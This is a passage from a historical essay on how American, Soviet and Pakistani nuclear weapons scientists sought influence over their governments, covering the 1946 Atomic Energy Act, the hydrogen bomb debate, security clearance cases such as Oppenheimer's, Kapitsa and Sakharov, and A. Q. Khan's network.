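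Furry had said that much would depend on whom Truman appointed. Truman's choice for chairman was David Lilienthal, a liberal who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, the government's regional power company. Only one of the first five commissioners, Robert Bacher, was a nuclear physicist. The commission had already adopted the Army's system for releasing secrets when it took over from the Army on 1 January 1947. Hewlett and Duncan report in *Atomic Shield* that by the spring of 1948 Louis Ridenour, a scientist who had campaigned for McMahon's bill, was complaining to Lilienthal that the commission was afraid to offend conservatives in Congress and the armed forces. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the commission kept custody of almost the whole nuclear stockpile under Truman, but the military took custody of nearly every weapon from Eisenhower's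 presidency onward.

### International control

The scientists agreed with the Franck Report that secrecy could only delay a Soviet bomb, so they wanted an international body to prevent an arms race. In November 1945 some of them began studying whether inspectors could detect weapons production at each stage. The War Department took over these studies in January and put several people from the movement on its committee. Others advised private groups drafting control plans. In February a dozen people, including the physicist I. I. Rabi, proposed in a letter to the New York Times that the United States stop producing bombs and their materials as a sign of good faith.

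The most important plan came from inside the government. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee that asked Lilienthal to lead a board of consultants, with Oppenheimer as its chief scientist. Oppenheimer began by teaching the board nuclear physics for two days. In March 1946 the board finished what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. It proposed a United Nations Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and inspect any plant that used much of it. Countries could use atomic energy for peaceful purposes but could not make weapons. The report relied on controlling materials rather than keeping secrets, as the scientists had urged. Neither Truman nor Byrnes liked it much, but after it was leaked, the State Department published it and people took it to be American policy.

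Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June, and Baruch changed it. He wanted penalties for violations to be set in advance, and he wanted to stop any member of the Security Council from vetoing them. The United States would keep its bombs until the Soviet Union had proved that it was not building its own. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that the Americans disarm first and that each country then police itself without international inspectors. In July, with neither side giving way, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Baruch told Truman in September that he saw no prospect of agreement, and the talks reached a formal deadlock by the spring of 1948.

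Oppenheimer and others resented Baruch's changes and thought he was ruining the plan's chances. Wellerstein judges Baruch less harshly, arguing that later nuclear treaties have shown enforcement and inspection to be real problems that any plan had to face. I find this partly persuasive. A softer American offer might have improved relations, but the original plan also required inspectors inside a closed country whose leader was secretly building a bomb. The scientists had little power over either side. They could get Americans to write to Congress, but Stalin did not depend on American voters or on American physicists staying at work.

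### Why the domestic campaign worked

The scientists gained access to senators through their knowledge. Almost none of the senators understood the subject they had to vote on, and they let the scientists teach it to them. But if scarce knowledge had decided the outcome, the May–Johnson bill should have had the advantage, because its supporters Oppenheimer, Lawrence and Fermi knew at least as much as its young opponents. The opponents also weakened any claim to be indispensable by arguing that there was "no secret to be kept". The government had some reason to keep scientists happy, since the wartime complex had decayed badly by the time Lilienthal took charge. But the campaign never made a collective threat to stop work, and I have found no sign that Congress voted out of fear of one.

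Postwar prestige explains more of the scientists' influence than the government's need for them does. The public admired the people who had built the bomb, and newspapers and civic groups wanted to hear from them. The spy scare is a rough test of this explanation. Between January and March 1946, the scientists' knowledge of atomic energy did not diminish and they became no easier to replace, but they lost influence quickly once Groves and others could present them as a security risk. This suggests that they had relied more on public trust than on the government's need for their work.

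The scientists kept civilian control but lost on secrecy, a difference that prestige alone cannot explain. They got most of what they wanted where powerful people shared their aim for other reasons. Many people outside the laboratories already disliked military rule in peacetime. In his letter, Truman traced the principle of civilian appointments to statutes dating from 1870, and even Eisenhower wanted to limit the Army's role. Free exchange of nuclear information had far fewer defenders once spies were in the news.

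Congress also had its own reasons to fight over the bill. By 7 September, Vandenberg had called for a joint congressional inquiry and McMahon had introduced a bill for federal control, according to the Evening Post's *Use of Atomic Energy* (1945). Both acted almost a month before the May–Johnson bill appeared, while the scientists were still keeping quiet. Wellerstein thinks McMahon saw a chance to make his name. But as the newspaper described it, McMahon's September bill was meant to keep private companies out of atomic energy. The case for a civilian commission and open research came largely from the scientists.

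The scientists may have had their largest effect in the first two weeks. Groves had expected Congress to accept the Army's bill largely unchanged, and May had planned only one day of hearings. The scientists' protests led to a second day and drew newspaper attention, which gave the bill's other opponents time to organise. Without that delay, McMahon might never have been able to offer an alternative.

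## The hydrogen bomb decision, loyalty programmes and revoked clearances, 1947 to 1954

The Atomic Energy Act gave scientists an official way to advise the new Atomic Energy Commission through the General Advisory Committee, made up of nine outside experts. Oppenheimer was its chairman, and Conant, Fermi and Rabi were members. The committee was influential, and Hewlett and Duncan note that it had overturned commission decisions. In October 1949 it advised against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered the work to proceed three months later, and in 1954 a government board counted the advice among its reasons for calling Oppenheimer a security risk.

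### The committee's reasons

The hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, would use an atomic bomb to set off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Interest in it grew in September 1949, when American aircraft detected radioactive traces of the first Soviet atomic test. The commission asked the committee what more it should be doing for the country's defence, and whether the country would use a Super if scientists could build one. Eight of the nine members met in Washington at the end of October. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden but had written that he would need to hear "some good arguments" before he could recommend against the programme.

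The General Advisory Committee (1949) was not opposed to nuclear weapons in general, and it wanted the commission to study new plants for fissionable material and work harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield. It thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a Super within five years, but nobody could be sure that a design would work without building and exploding it. Once scientists had solved ignition, they could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding deuterium, which was cheap. A small Super would be no more economical than ordinary atomic bombs, so the reason to build a Super was to devastate a very large area. By the committee's figures, a bomb with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb would devastate 20 to 100 times the area.

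All eight members thought it would be wrong to start an all-out effort to build the Super then, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise. Oppenheimer, Conant and four others wanted an unconditional commitment not to build it. They wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide", and that the country could answer a Soviet Super with its large stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test from a distance, so the pledge did not have to wait for inspectors. Hewlett and Duncan presume that the two would reluctantly have favoured development if other countries had refused.

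Much of this was advice about war, morality and Soviet behaviour. In 1945 Oppenheimer and Fermi had signed a statement that scientists had no special competence in such matters. Hewlett and Duncan argue that by opposing the bomb on other than technical grounds, the committee's members gave up the protection from political attack that they had as technical advisers. Senator McMahon, who now chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, said they had gone far beyond their competence. But the commission had asked them whether the country would use the weapon, which is not a technical question. Supporters of the Super also gave political advice, which Congress welcomed.

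### The rival advisers

The Super's leading scientific supporter was Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist who had been interested in it for years. In early October Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez visited Teller at Los Alamos on their way to Washington. Teller suggested that they press for a new reactor to make tritium, another form of hydrogen that the bomb seemed likely to need. By 10 October, more than two weeks before the advisory committee met, Lawrence and Alvarez had talked to the commission's staff, a senior Pentagon official and McMahon.

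Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, made the same case inside the government. He wanted a "quantum jump" in weapons to restore the lead over the Soviet Union. Strauss raised the Super with an aide to Truman. The president seemed to know nothing about it but was immediately interested, and he wanted Strauss to bring the issue to the White House quickly.

On 21 October Oppenheimer wrote to Conant that "two experienced promoters", Lawrence and Teller, were changing opinion, though the technical prospects were little better than seven years earlier. He wasn't sure the hydrogen bomb would work, or that anyone could get it to a target "except by ox cart". But he was worried because Congress and the military had seized on it as the answer to the Soviet test.

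The supporters did not win the technical argument in the committee. Fermi objected that Lawrence's staff had too little experience with reactors, and Robert Serber, whom Lawrence had sent to present the reactor proposal, privately thought the Super as then conceived would never work. But Truman needed only enough reputable scientists who supported the bomb to show that experts disagreed. Lawrence had a Nobel Prize, and Harold Urey, another laureate and a leader of the campaign for civilian control, publicly backed the bomb in January. Their support gave the government an alternative source of advice, which in Emerson's terms made it less dependent on the committee.

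### Truman's decision

The commissioners also split. In November Lilienthal and two others advised against developing the Super at that time, while Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly first and go ahead if that failed. McMahon sent Truman a 5,000-word letter arguing that one large explosion was morally no different from many smaller ones that did the same damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw no need for a crash programme, but wanted to find out promptly whether the bomb was possible. They thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have one.

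In January the Joint Chiefs wrote a critique of the committee's position, and Lilienthal tried to send it to Oppenheimer. A White House official replied that Truman regarded the paper as confidential advice and that only the commissioners should see it. The committee therefore could not answer the main military objections to its advice. Its members still had their posts and clearances, but they depended on the president for the information they needed to take part.

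Truman made the decision on 31 January 1950, in a meeting of less than ten minutes with Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence. He said the United States should never use such weapons but had to make them because of Soviet behaviour. He also said there was now too much public excitement for a quiet study of the issues.

That afternoon, some members of the committee thought they should resign. Lilienthal urged them not to leave so soon that people would take it as a protest. They also had a duty to keep silent while everyone else debated the subject. They could still have used either of Hirschman's two options, exit and voice, but their sense of duty to the government discouraged them from doing so in public. A mass resignation probably wouldn't have changed the decision, because Truman had already announced it and Congress strongly supported it. It might have been a more serious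 threat in November, when he was still undecided.

### Willing scientists and the founding of Livermore

The government did need some scarce people to build the bomb. Paul Fine, a physicist on the commission's staff, estimated that an all-out effort would take at least three years and require some of the talented wartime scientists to return to Los Alamos. Teller particularly wanted Hans Bethe, who had led the laboratory's theoretical division during the war. Bethe seemed inclined to accept, then refused after long discussions with Teller and Oppenheimer. He had decided that the world would not be worth preserving after a war with such weapons, even for the winners.

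Bethe's refusal did the project little harm. Stanislaw Ulam, John von Neumann and others were already working on the theory, but they still lacked a workable design and needed electronic computers that engineers had not finished building. Ulam and Teller found a workable design early in 1951, and even Oppenheimer then accepted that the work should go ahead. Bethe, who had returned to weapons work after the Korean War began, helped with the calculations. Los Alamos exploded the first full-scale hydrogen device in the Pacific on 1 November 1952.

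Herbert York, a physicist who worked on the bomb, later concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's opposition had been basically correct. Its technical doubts were reasonable, since the design Teller was promoting in 1949 did not work. But supporters of the bomb could reply that scientists found a better design only because Truman had told them to keep looking.

Teller was unhappy with the effort at Los Alamos and campaigned for a second weapons laboratory. When the commission refused, he went to the Joint Committee and the Defense Department. By March 1952 he had so many allies that the commission concluded it would have to give way. It chose Livermore, California, where Lawrence's Berkeley laboratory could run the new laboratory as a branch. Livermore opened in September with York as its first director.

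Once Livermore opened, officials could offer a project to one laboratory if designers at the other resisted it, and the threat of losing work to a competitor gave both a reason to cooperate. There had been no strike at Los Alamos for Livermore to break, and it opened too late to design the 1952 device. Its first two test devices, in 1953, produced far smaller explosions than planned. Individual designers gained a second possible employer, but the same commission paid for both laboratories and controlled the clearances at each.

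Teller also showed that a weapons scientist could get a great deal from the state, but he was asking for more weapons work, which powerful people in Congress and the Pentagon already wanted.

### Clearance as a means of discipline

A bomb designer who loses a security clearance loses the job at once and much of the expertise over the next few years. Unlike a chemist who loses a university job and can still read the journals, the designer can't read the latest test results, attend meetings about them or talk freely with former colleagues about their work. Officials can also dismiss an uncleared critic by saying that the secret evidence would change the critic's mind. The government can revoke a clearance without accusing anyone of a crime. For that reason the measure also appealed to the Soviet state, which later used it against Andrei Sakharov.

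Federal loyalty checks expanded even though earlier ones had found very little. *An Administrative History of Personnel Security Programs in the Atomic Energy Commission* (Wulf, 1976) reports that wartime investigators reviewed several thousand complaints against federal employees, which led to 36 dismissals. A government committee called these results "utterly disproportionate to the resources expended", but members of Congress still worried about communists in government.

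In March 1947 Truman ordered loyalty investigations of all civilian employees of the executive branch. Agencies were to refuse or dismiss anyone they had reasonable grounds to believe disloyal. A 1950 law allowed the heads of 11 agencies to dismiss people on national security grounds without outside review. President Eisenhower's order of April 1953 extended such powers across the government and required agencies to find that employing a person was clearly consistent with national security. People could now lose their jobs for their habits or their friends even if nobody doubted their loyalty.

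The 1946 Act already required the Atomic Energy Commission and its contractors to wait for FBI checks. The Nuclear Museum estimates that by 1950 about 10% of American scientists and engineers had to make loyalty pledges to keep their clearances. This estimate doesn't show how many were punished, and nobody has a good total for the scientists who lost work, partly because some withdrew their applications or never applied.

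*A State of Rumor* (Wang, 2016) describes the case of Robert Vought, a physicist who had taken part in the Pennsylvania project to reconstruct the atomic bomb's design from published sources. When the Atomic Energy Commission questioned his clearance in 1948, its charges did not include the project, but much of his hearing was about it. In February 1949 the commission told him that he would not have endangered security, but he had already taken a job elsewhere. Wang notes that if the case had arisen a few years later, he would not have had a hearing, because the new job would have made the question moot.

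Some scientists fought back successfully. Badash, in *Science in the McCarthy Period*, describes Paul Lee, a physicist who was the CIA's deputy director for science. During a lie-detector interview around 1950, Lee refused to name friends with left-wing views. The agency asked for his resignation and told him not to expect any job that needed a clearance. About a dozen scientists testified for Lee, one of them from a stretcher, and he won his clearance back. Badash thinks Lee's strong legal case, with its implied threat to sue for lost earnings, was decisive.

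### Edward Condon

The best-known case before Oppenheimer's was Edward Condon's. Condon had helped draft McMahon's bill and now ran the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. On 1 March 1948 the House Committee on Un-American Activities, which investigated alleged communists, called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". Wang (2001) shows how weak the evidence was. The committee quoted an FBI letter that said Condon had been in contact with an alleged spy, but left out the next sentence, which said there was no evidence that these contacts had anything to do with spying.

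Condon had far more support than most accused people. The Commerce Department's loyalty board had already cleared him, and the atomic energy commissioners did so later that year. Nine Nobel laureates and 70 members of the National Academy of Sciences endorsed a dinner in his honour. Truman appeared on stage with Condon and denounced smears against scientists.

The House committee revived its charges against Condon in 1951, and new rules required him to undergo another loyalty review. He left that August to direct research at Corning Glass Works. Badash says the committee forced him out, while Wang attributes his departure to frustration at the prospect of another political fight and to Corning's high salary. In June 1954 Condon received a clearance for a Navy project at Corning. The secretary of the navy revoked it in October after a newspaper reported that Condon had been cleared, and Vice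 President Richard Nixon took credit for the revocation. Condon pointed out that four boards had cleared him, but in December he gave up rather than face a fifth review.

The government could keep reopening the case with little effort, but each review took months of Condon's life, and he had to win every one to keep his access to secret work. Losing that access also hurt his prospects elsewhere. New York University withdrew an offer amid rumours that hiring him would cost it federal money, and a new navy secretary, who was also a trustee of the University of Pennsylvania, blocked a permanent job there. Condon finally found a secure post in 1956 at Washington University in St Louis. Arthur Compton, the wartime head of the Chicago laboratory, had earlier hired other targets of anticommunist attacks there as chancellor.

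### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer, had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the American military during the war. In 1950 the Army withdrew his clearance because investigators believed he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. Qian could no longer do much of his work, so he prepared to return to China. Customs officers seized his papers, and immigration officials detained him for about two weeks.

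Immigration officials then ordered Qian's deportation as a former communist, but other officials stopped him from leaving because he knew too much about rockets. He spent five years under restrictions in the Los Angeles area, teaching at Caltech but cut off from secret research. The United States let him go in 1955, during negotiations with China over detained Americans. China soon put him in charge of a new missile research institute, and he became a leader of the country's missile and space programmes.

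The five-year wait presumably made Qian's knowledge of particular American rockets less useful. He kept his training and his ability to build a research organisation, which very few people in China could do. Losing him harmed the United States much more than the Condon case did, because Condon's skills stayed in the country. A government that withdraws a scientist's clearance loses the use of his skills, but he remains valuable to a rival.

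### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer had left the advisory committee in 1952 but was still a consultant to the commission, which Strauss now chaired. In November 1953 William Borden, who had been McMahon's chief aide on the Joint Committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. Atomic Archive's *The Red Scare* says that McMahon pressed Eisenhower to give the order, but McMahon had died in July 1952, before Eisenhower's election. Strauss gave Oppenheimer the chance to resign quietly. He refused because he thought resigning would mean agreeing that he was unfit to serve.

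The commission made 24 allegations. Most concerned Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives and his support for left-wing causes before and during the war. Officials had known about all this when the commission cleared him in 1947. The most damaging allegation concerned a friend who had told him during the war about a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer had rejected the idea, but reported it late and lied to security officers about the details. The last allegation was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman's decision, and had persuaded other scientists not to work on it, in effect organising a refusal to work. Hewlett and Duncan's account gives little support for the claim that he dissuaded Bethe, because Oppenheimer had reserved judgement when Bethe and Teller visited him.

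A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in private from 12 April to 6 May 1954. The hearing was officially an inquiry, but the commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, conducted it like a prosecution. Robb and the board could read secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not, and the FBI had been listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with those lawyers. Robb also used the 1949 advice against him. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer testified that the committee's opposition had not been unqualified or permanent. Robb then read out the line Oppenheimer had signed, "We believe a super bomb should never be produced".

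| | Security board, 27 May 1954 | Atomic Energy Commission, 29 June 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote against clearance | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Dissenter | Ward Evans, a chemist | Henry Smyth, a physicist |
| Loyalty | All three members considered him loyal | One of the five called him disloyal |
| Main reasons | Disregard for security rules, openness to influence, lack of candour, conduct over the hydrogen bomb | Defects of character, including dishonesty, and communist associations |

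The only scientist on the hearing board and the only scientist on the commission both voted to restore Oppenheimer's clearance. The commission's majority opinion did not rely on his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, perhaps because Strauss and his colleagues saw how alarming it would be to punish a man for his advice. Oppenheimer's lies to security officers were a real reason for concern, and an ordinary employee might have lost a clearance for them. But officials had known the main facts for years and acted only after he had made powerful enemies over policy.

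Oppenheimer's contract was due to expire the day after the commission's vote. Rabi had testified that "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him" (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, edited by Polenberg, 2002). But letting the contract lapse would have ended only one advisory job. Other parts of the government could still have asked for Oppenheimer's opinion as long as he had a clearance.

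Many physicists were furious, and hundreds of people at Los Alamos signed a protest. They directed much of their anger at Teller, who had told the board that he would feel safer with the country's vital interests in other hands. Alvarez also testified against Oppenheimer, although Atomic Archive calls Teller the only major scientist to do so. Teller suffered the most for his testimony, and many old friends refused to speak to him. His influence in Washington and at Livermore didn't depend on their goodwill, and he kept it.

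In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision against Oppenheimer because the Atomic Energy Commission had broken its own rules. She did not rule on whether he should have had a security clearance. Oppenheimer had died in 1967 without regaining it.

### The effect on advice and on weapons work

Eisenhower worried about losing the scientists' cooperation. Badash quotes him as wanting to handle the case so that "all our scientists are not made out to be Reds". Many people feared that scientists would refuse to advise or work for the government afterwards. Badash calls such refusal perhaps the scientists' greatest weapon, but finds little evidence that they used it.

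Two weeks after the verdict, the advisory committee was back at work. The General Advisory Committee (1954) met in New Mexico from 12 to 15 July for weapons briefings by Los Alamos and the Sandia Corporation, which engineered the bombs' non-nuclear parts. Every member attended except Eugene Wigner. Rabi, who had defended Oppenheimer only weeks earlier, chaired the committee.

Scientists did make smaller refusals. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky left the University of California over its loyalty oath, and Teller turned down a job there that was open because someone else had refused to sign. John Edsall, a biochemist at Harvard, said in 1955 that he would take no money from agencies that denied others grants for unclassified research on political grounds. These protests posed little threat to the weapons programme. Panofsky, for example, moved to Stanford, so the country still had his expertise.

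Open science probably suffered more. A committee of the Federation of American Scientists collected about 60 cases of foreign scientists whose visas the government had refused or indefinitely delayed by 1952. It estimated the true number at more than three times that, or about half of those who applied. Organisers moved international meetings in psychology, genetics and astronomy out of the United States. Badash believes scientists protested more effectively than other groups, but he calls their victories few and minor, and most of his examples are people who chose to fight.

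The clearest sign of a chilling effect is in scientists' public statements. Drueding found that members of the atomic scientists' movement began to police what they said, with memos telling them to separate political opinions from scientific facts. By 1950 the movement had largely collapsed, partly from fear but also because it had run short of money and lost hope of international control. A scientist who wanted to keep a clearance now had good reason to avoid the kind of campaign that had helped defeat the May–Johnson bill.

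The weapons programme shows no comparable sign of harm. Los Alamos and Livermore kept designing and testing new bombs through the 1950s. They might have worked faster, or chosen different weapons, if nobody had feared losing a clearance, but there is no way to measure this. Even Oppenheimer's strongest defenders did not stay away from government for long. Bethe and Rabi, who had both testified for him, were advising the White House by the end of 1957.

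## Weapons scientists in the Soviet Union and Pakistan

Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954 but stayed free, and colleagues angry about it could sign protests or take other jobs. Soviet weapons scientists could not organise or leave the country, though they could sometimes refuse to join a project. Andrei Sakharov, later the best-known designer of Soviet hydrogen bombs, turned down the atomic bomb project a couple of times before joining the hydrogen bomb work, the historian David Holloway recalls in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). But a scientist who publicly gave moral reasons for refusing would have been in danger.

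These scientists were hard to replace, which got them comfortable lives, research money and sometimes a colleague's release from prison, but rarely a say over weapons policy.

### Kapitsa's letters to Stalin

Pyotr Kapitsa, an experimental physicist, worked at Cambridge for thirteen years until 1934, when the Soviet authorities refused to let him return there after a visit home. Unable to leave, he wrote to Stalin. In a 1990 review of Kapitsa's letters in The New York Review of Books, Holloway counted 24 published letters to Stalin and one short note in reply.

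Some of Kapitsa's letters worked. The secret police arrested the theoretical physicist Lev Landau in April 1938. Kapitsa wrote to Stalin the same day, but Landau stayed in prison. A year later Kapitsa told Vyacheslav Molotov, the premier, that he needed Landau to explain some new findings about liquid helium. The police released Landau after Kapitsa vouched for him in writing.

After Hiroshima, Stalin put a nine-member committee under Lavrenty Beria, the longtime head of the secret police, in charge of a crash programme to build a bomb. Its only scientists were Pyotr Kapitsa and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director. In October 1945 Kapitsa wrote to Stalin that the country would eventually have to raise scientists to the rank of "patriarch", like the head of the church who had once stood beside the emperor. In November he compared Beria to a conductor who waved the baton without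 understanding the score. He proposed requiring a scientist's signature on administrators' orders, which would have given scientists a formal veto. In both letters he asked to leave the project.

Stalin let Kapitsa leave the bomb project in December. Beria spread a rumour that Kapitsa did not want to work on the bomb, and some people in the West later took this for a moral stand. Holloway finds no support for either claim in Kapitsa's letters. Kapitsa objected to Beria's management and to copying the Americans, not to a Soviet bomb. Kozhevnikov (1991) suspects that Kapitsa was bluffing about resigning and wanted to run the project himself. This is an inference from phrases such as Kapitsa's complaint that he had "no power to do things my way", but it fits his proposal for a single commander.

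If it was a bluff, Stalin had little reason to give in. Kurchatov was already directing the science, and the spy Klaus Fuchs had supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, which made any one physicist's ideas less necessary. Kapitsa also offered a cheaper route than the American one, but Stalin was not trying to save money. Kurchatov's notes (1946) of a meeting that January record Stalin telling him to build the bomb "on a Russian scale" and promising all the help he needed.

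Beria later asked for permission to arrest Kapitsa. Stalin answered, "I will remove him for you, but don't you touch him." Officials then attacked Kapitsa's method of making industrial oxygen. The first commission found only slight defects, so the government ordered a wider review and added three engineers whom Kapitsa considered his opponents. In August 1946 he lost his post as director of his institute. He did small experiments at his country house until after Stalin's death and became director again in 1955.

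### Comfort and fear in the bomb project

Physicists on the Soviet bomb project lived far better than most Soviet citizens. Physics Today's *The life and fate of a Soviet physicist* contrasts them with Lev Shubnikov, a pioneer of low-temperature physics whom the secret police executed in 1937, at 36. A decade later, Stalin was giving bomb physicists resources, comfort and a little academic freedom in the closed town of Arzamas-16. They had "every available luxury", according to The Independent's review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). Prisoners mined uranium and put up reactor buildings for the same project, and few went free even after completing their sentences.

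Beria kept his own representative at every nuclear plant. Scientists told a story that he had drawn up a list of punishments in case the first test failed, and that after it succeeded he crossed out "execution" and wrote in "Hero of Socialist Labour". The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books in 1995, reported as fact that Beria and Stalin had such a list of people to arrest. Holloway says nobody has found one and doubts that one existed, but he thinks the story shows how the scientists understood their position.

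Soviet weapons scientists could sometimes protect each other. A party group came to the weapons laboratory to investigate Lev Altshuler, a physicist who had openly defended genetics against the party's favoured biologist. Yuli Khariton, the laboratory's scientific head, told Beria that he needed Altshuler. Beria asked, "You really need him?" and left Altshuler alone when Khariton said yes. The state gave up almost nothing by granting this request and the one for Landau, whereas Kapitsa's proposed veto would have taken control of the project away from Beria.

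The project's leaders also gave similar tasks to separate groups. Two teams worked on the hydrogen bomb from 1948, and only one saw the intelligence from Fuchs. Kozhevnikov suggests that Beria may have liked this arrangement because it kept scientists dependent on the centre. But the Americans had also pursued several methods at once to save time, so the same aim could explain the Soviet arrangement.

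### Did the bomb save Soviet physics?

Many physicists believed that the bomb had saved their subject from the fate of genetics. In August 1948 the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, defeated the geneticists at a conference by announcing that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Physicists at Moscow University then saw a chance to attack their rivals at the Academy of Sciences, who had more prestige and better access to money and journals. They accused the academy physicists of being too deferential to the West and of "idealism", which meant accepting interpretations of modern physics that seemed to deny an independent material world. A committee spent three months preparing a national conference of 600 people for 21 March 1949, but it never took place.

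In the usual story, Kurchatov warned Beria that the conference would disrupt work on the bomb, which depended on relativity and quantum mechanics. Stalin then supposedly cancelled it, saying "Leave them in peace. We can always shoot them later." In his 1994 book, Holloway accepted that Kurchatov had intervened, and argued that by protecting physics the bomb had also protected "a small element of civil society".

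The evidence for this story is weak. *We can always shoot them later* (Baxter, 2009) reviews Ethan Pollock's archival history of the period and notes that the records give no explicit reason for the cancellation. Baxter still thinks the bomb is the obvious explanation, but calls Stalin's remark alleged. Kozhevnikov wrote in 1991 that Kurchatov had probably intervened, but changed his mind after studying the party archives. His later paper, *President of Stalin's Academy* (1996, published under the spelling Kojevnikov), reports finding no document that supports the story and no sign that Beria or Stalin was involved. Kurchatov's position was insecure because he had not yet produced a bomb, and no one could safely argue that correct philosophy would harm correct physics.

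Kojevnikov instead credits a quiet manoeuvre by Sergei Vavilov, the academy's president. On 2 April the minister of higher education proposed 10 May as a new date. A week later the party's propaganda chief recommended a postponement without naming a date, and the Central Committee's Secretariat agreed, apparently without much thought. The minister would hardly have proposed a new date if he had known that Stalin had already stopped the conference. But Vavilov's part is also largely guesswork, and a private talk between Kurchatov and Beria might have left no document. Vizgin (1999), in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, still concludes that physicists used the bomb effectively as a shield and saved physics from a fate like biology's.

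Physics may also have been in less danger than the story implies. The draft resolution criticised Landau, Kapitsa and others, and asked for more research money for universities. Kojevnikov thinks the resolution would have changed who held power in physics but would not have banned any theory. Ichikawa, in *Soviet Physicists during the War*, warns against exaggerating the role of ideology in the dispute, which also grew out of jealousy and material grievances.

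There is better evidence that bomb work protected the people who did it. Kojevnikov found that the conference's organisers criticised no one on the project. When Stalin had leading Kremlin doctors, most of them Jewish, arrested in 1952, the state spared the Jewish physicists on the project because it needed them. Landau said this was the first time the atomic bomb had served as a defensive weapon. The physicists were protected as long as they were useful, but we can't say that they used that protection to stop the conference.

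### Sakharov

Sakharov's first hydrogen bomb design worked in August 1953. According to the Scotland-Russia Forum (2024), the state made him a full member of the academy that year and a Hero of Socialist Labour, an honour he received three times. After a more powerful test in 1955, he saw birds writhing on the ground with burnt eyes and began to think about his own responsibility.

By 1958 Sakharov believed that fallout from continued testing could cause hundreds of thousands of casualties or more. In a memoir passage reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), he describes a plan to do without tests. The Soviet Union would wait at least a year before testing again, redesign its weapons so that it could deploy them untested, and rely more on computers and partial experiments. The plan reduced what the state would lose by agreeing. Khrushchev turned it down,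 and testing resumed that autumn.

Another pause in testing began at the end of 1958. When Khrushchev decided to end it in 1961, Sakharov was the only scientist to object openly, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. He argued that new tests would bring little technical benefit and damage international security. According to sakharov.space, Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. Sakharov obeyed and led the development of the 50-megaton bomb that the Soviet Union exploded on 30 October, the largest in history. In 1962 he tried desperately to stop a test he considered technically unnecessary, but failed. He called this "the most terrible lesson".

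The Atomic Heritage Foundation credits Sakharov with helping to persuade Soviet leaders to sign the 1963 test ban. In *Dear Mr. Krushchev*, Adamskii recalls that other weapons physicists lobbied for it too. The ban still allowed underground tests, so it did not stop weapons development.

In 1968 Sakharov sent abroad an essay on peaceful coexistence and intellectual freedom, and the New York Times published it in full. The state took him off secret work but did not arrest him. He campaigned for human rights and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. In 1980, after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, the authorities exiled him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. Mikhail Gorbachev allowed him to return to Moscow in 1986.

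Holloway thinks Sakharov's honours gave him a kind of protection. Yuri Orlov, another physicist in the human rights movement, had no comparable record of service to the state, and in 1978 a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp. The two men were active at the same time, so the softening of Soviet rule after Stalin does not by itself explain the difference in their treatment. Sakharov's fame abroad probably helped him too.

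Imprisoning Sakharov, a three-time Hero of Socialist Labour, would have embarrassed the government, so it had a reason to leave him alone. But it had no such reason to follow his advice. It already had his designs, and other physicists could improve them, so ignoring him didn't delay its weapons work. He might have had more leverage in the early 1950s, before his first bomb worked, but he believed then that the country needed it.

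### A. Q. Khan's network

Abdul Qadeer Khan gained far more independence in Pakistan than Kapitsa or Sakharov had in the Soviet Union. Khan was a metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He copied centrifuge designs there and learned which firms made the parts. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, he offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. He came home at the end of 1975 and soon complained about working under the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission. In 1976 Bhutto gave him a separate organisation with few outside checks.

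Khan was hard to replace partly because of his contacts. He bought parts through front companies and foreign middlemen who dealt with him and his associates, so the government could not simply hand this network to another engineer. The network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

The government never depended wholly on Khan. The Atomic Energy Commission designed its own bomb and carried out Pakistan's first nuclear tests in 1998. But Khan courted journalists, and much of the public regarded him as the father of the bomb. In 2001 President Pervez Musharraf removed him from his laboratory and made him an adviser, which suggests that the state no longer needed him to run it.

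In October 2003 inspectors found centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya. On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on television to passing on nuclear technology and said he had acted without the government's permission. Musharraf pardoned him the next day and refused to let foreign investigators question him directly. Khan spent the next five years under house arrest, during which he withdrew his confession.

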